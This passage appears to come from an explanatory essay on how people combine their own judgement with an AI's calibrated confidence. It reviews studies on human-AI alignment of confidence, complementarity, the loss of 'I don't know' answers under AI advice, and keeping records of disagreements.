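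Some of the 0.15 comes from the way the game worked. In the exaggerated group, whenever the extra cards pointed to the wrong colour, the AI's number pointed to the right one. In the misleading group, both could point to the wrong colour, which left the player with no correct cue. The players with better alignment therefore had a more helpful AI when the cards were misleading, and they didn't necessarily use its number more skilfully. The theorem explains little of the difference, because the best monotone policy would have scored almost the same in every group.

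Because the game was artificial, the researchers could set the alignment and know the best guess in every round. Their results show that the same calibrated numbers can help people more or less depending on what else those people have seen. But the players had no expertise and the researchers chose the conflicts, so the game can't show how often a doctor's or an editor's knowledge conflicts with an AI's ratings in this way. The gain of 0.02 is more relevant to developers, because they can correct an AI's numbers but can't choose what users know.

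### Learning when to overrule the AI

A user also has to discover which policy works. Many people never learned to use the reversed confidence scale in the experiment by Li and Steyvers, even though the reversal applied to every judgement. A reversal that affects only the statements a user doubts would presumably be harder to notice.

Alignment makes the learning easier, according to Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*. With perfect alignment, the best policy is one cut-off on the AI's number for each level of the user's own confidence. A user with four levels of confidence and an AI with ten ratings would have four cut-offs to learn, instead of a separate decision for each of 40 combinations. Over T decisions, a learner's total loss compared with the best policy can be kept to roughly

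√(levels of own confidence × T × log T).

Without alignment, every learner will in some situations lose at least an amount that grows with √(levels × AI ratings × T), so learning to use an AI with finer ratings can take longer.

The researchers tested this by running learning algorithms on the records from the card game and the four earlier tasks. An algorithm that looked for cut-offs lost less than one that treated each combination separately, even though alignment was imperfect. The exception was the income task, where the chance of a high income often fell as the advice became more confident. The learners were simulated, so the result shows how hard the problem is, rather than how fast people solve it. The algorithms also received the correct answer after every decision, which users rarely do.

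### Whether people and AI do better together

A person can improve on an AI only where the two make different mistakes. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people made predictions and then saw an AI's well-calibrated confidence, worded as "N times out of 10". They relied on the AI more when its confidence was higher, as they should, but their final predictions were no more accurate than predictions made without seeing it.

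The people were right about 65% of the time alone, and the AI about 75%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, at least one of them would have been right in 91% of cases (1 − 0.35 × 0.25), so knowing when to switch between their answers would have helped a lot. If the person had also been wrong whenever the AI was, at least one would have been right in only 75% of cases, and always following the AI would have been the best anyone could do. Zhang and colleagues think the second situation was closer to the truth, because people and the AI tended to fail on the same cases. As in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong doesn't help a user who has no better answer.

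The best form of help may also depend on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 people visual puzzles with an AI that was right 60% of the time. People working alone solved 24.6%. Those who saw the AI's answer with a probability for each option solved 60.5%, but this was not significantly better than seeing only the answer. Another 80 people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with an equally accurate AI. Those who saw probabilities got 47.0% right, about the same as the 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. Those who saw an explanation written by the AI got 72.5% right, the only group to beat the AI.

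Written explanations worked less well on the puzzles. When the AI was wrong, people who read an explanation found the right answer only 16% of the time, compared with 38% for people who saw probabilities. With 20 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance. Readers can check a logical argument, but a description of a visual pattern may only sound convincing.

We can learn little about calibrated probabilities from these results, because the researchers chose the questions so that the AI got exactly four in ten wrong. Choosing questions this way can spoil the AI's calibration, as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam could. The researchers also tried a simple rule that accepted the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far apart and otherwise kept the person's. On the puzzles, this rule would have scored 69.5%, higher than either the people or the AI. But they devised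 it after the experiment, so it needs to be tested on new people.

### Losing "I don't know"

When evidence is weak, it is sometimes right to withhold judgement. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI almost always got wrong, so that relying on it would be a mistake. In the last three experiments, some people earned $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one.

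| Experiment | People | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could ask the AI | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| Repeat with stored AI answers | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| No money at stake / money at stake | 812 | 17% / 21% | 1% / 2% |
| Same, with reminders of the stakes | 843 | 32% / 41% | 2% / 8% |
| Same, AI's answer always on screen | 853 | 35% / 39% | 1% / 7% |

When no money was at stake, people with the AI got 9.2% of the questions right, while people without it got 27.5% right. Some people with the AI must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with the AI were also far more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

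Monetary rewards and penalties helped a little. In the experiment with reminders, people consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy with it rose from 11% to 16%. But the penalty for a wrong answer equalled the reward for a right one, so people should have answered only when they were at least 50% sure. People with the AI were right on 16% of the questions and wrong on about 76%, so they lost about six cents per question. Those without it lost about half a cent per question, and they would have lost nothing by never answering.

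The AI gave answers without probabilities, so the experiments don't show what people would do with a wrong answer marked "20% likely to be true". Participants also had no warning that the AI was not usually right, so the results don't show that people are foolish to trust one that is. The researchers say it is untested whether usually correct advice reduces "I don't know" responses as much. The large effect is still a good reason to display a low probability next to a doubtful answer.

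By contrast, *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), a news item from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes a study in which people gave too much weight to their own judgement, even after learning how good they and their adviser were. They missed the most benefit when the adviser was best. This may be compatible with the film-question finding, because most people had no answer of their own to those questions. In the first puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%.

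### Keeping a record of disagreements

A user can learn how to combine their judgement with an AI's by writing down their own probability before looking at the AI's. After seeing "80%", nobody can reliably say what they would have thought without it. A user with no opinion should write down the base rate, or 50% if they don't know it, rather than force a guess. Committing to a number first might make some people more stubborn, but without that record they can't measure whether their doubts about the AI's probabilities are justified.

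Disagreements are the cases worth following up, since a user who agrees with the AI would usually do the same thing whichever of the two they trusted. Suppose the pharmacist finds out the truth of 40 statements on which she and the AI disagreed, and the AI was right about 30. That is 75%, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so she should normally defer to it. But her notes may show that she was right in nine of the ten cases where she knew of a recent change and in only one of the other 30. She then has a good reason to overrule the AI about recent changes and little reason to do so otherwise. Ten cases is a small sample, so she should keep counting.

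As with any test collection, she also has to check a random sample of the statements she dropped, not only the ones that caused problems.

Colleagues who do similar work can pool their records, though they may mean different levels of confidence by "fairly sure". With a few hundred cases, they can group the statements by their own confidence and check whether, within each group, statements the AI rated higher were true more often. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest using such records to compare the alignment of different models and to correct a model's numbers for each level of the user's confidence. If higher-rated statements were true less often in one group, as with the statements the pharmacist doubted, users can check that group by hand until someone corrects the model's numbers.
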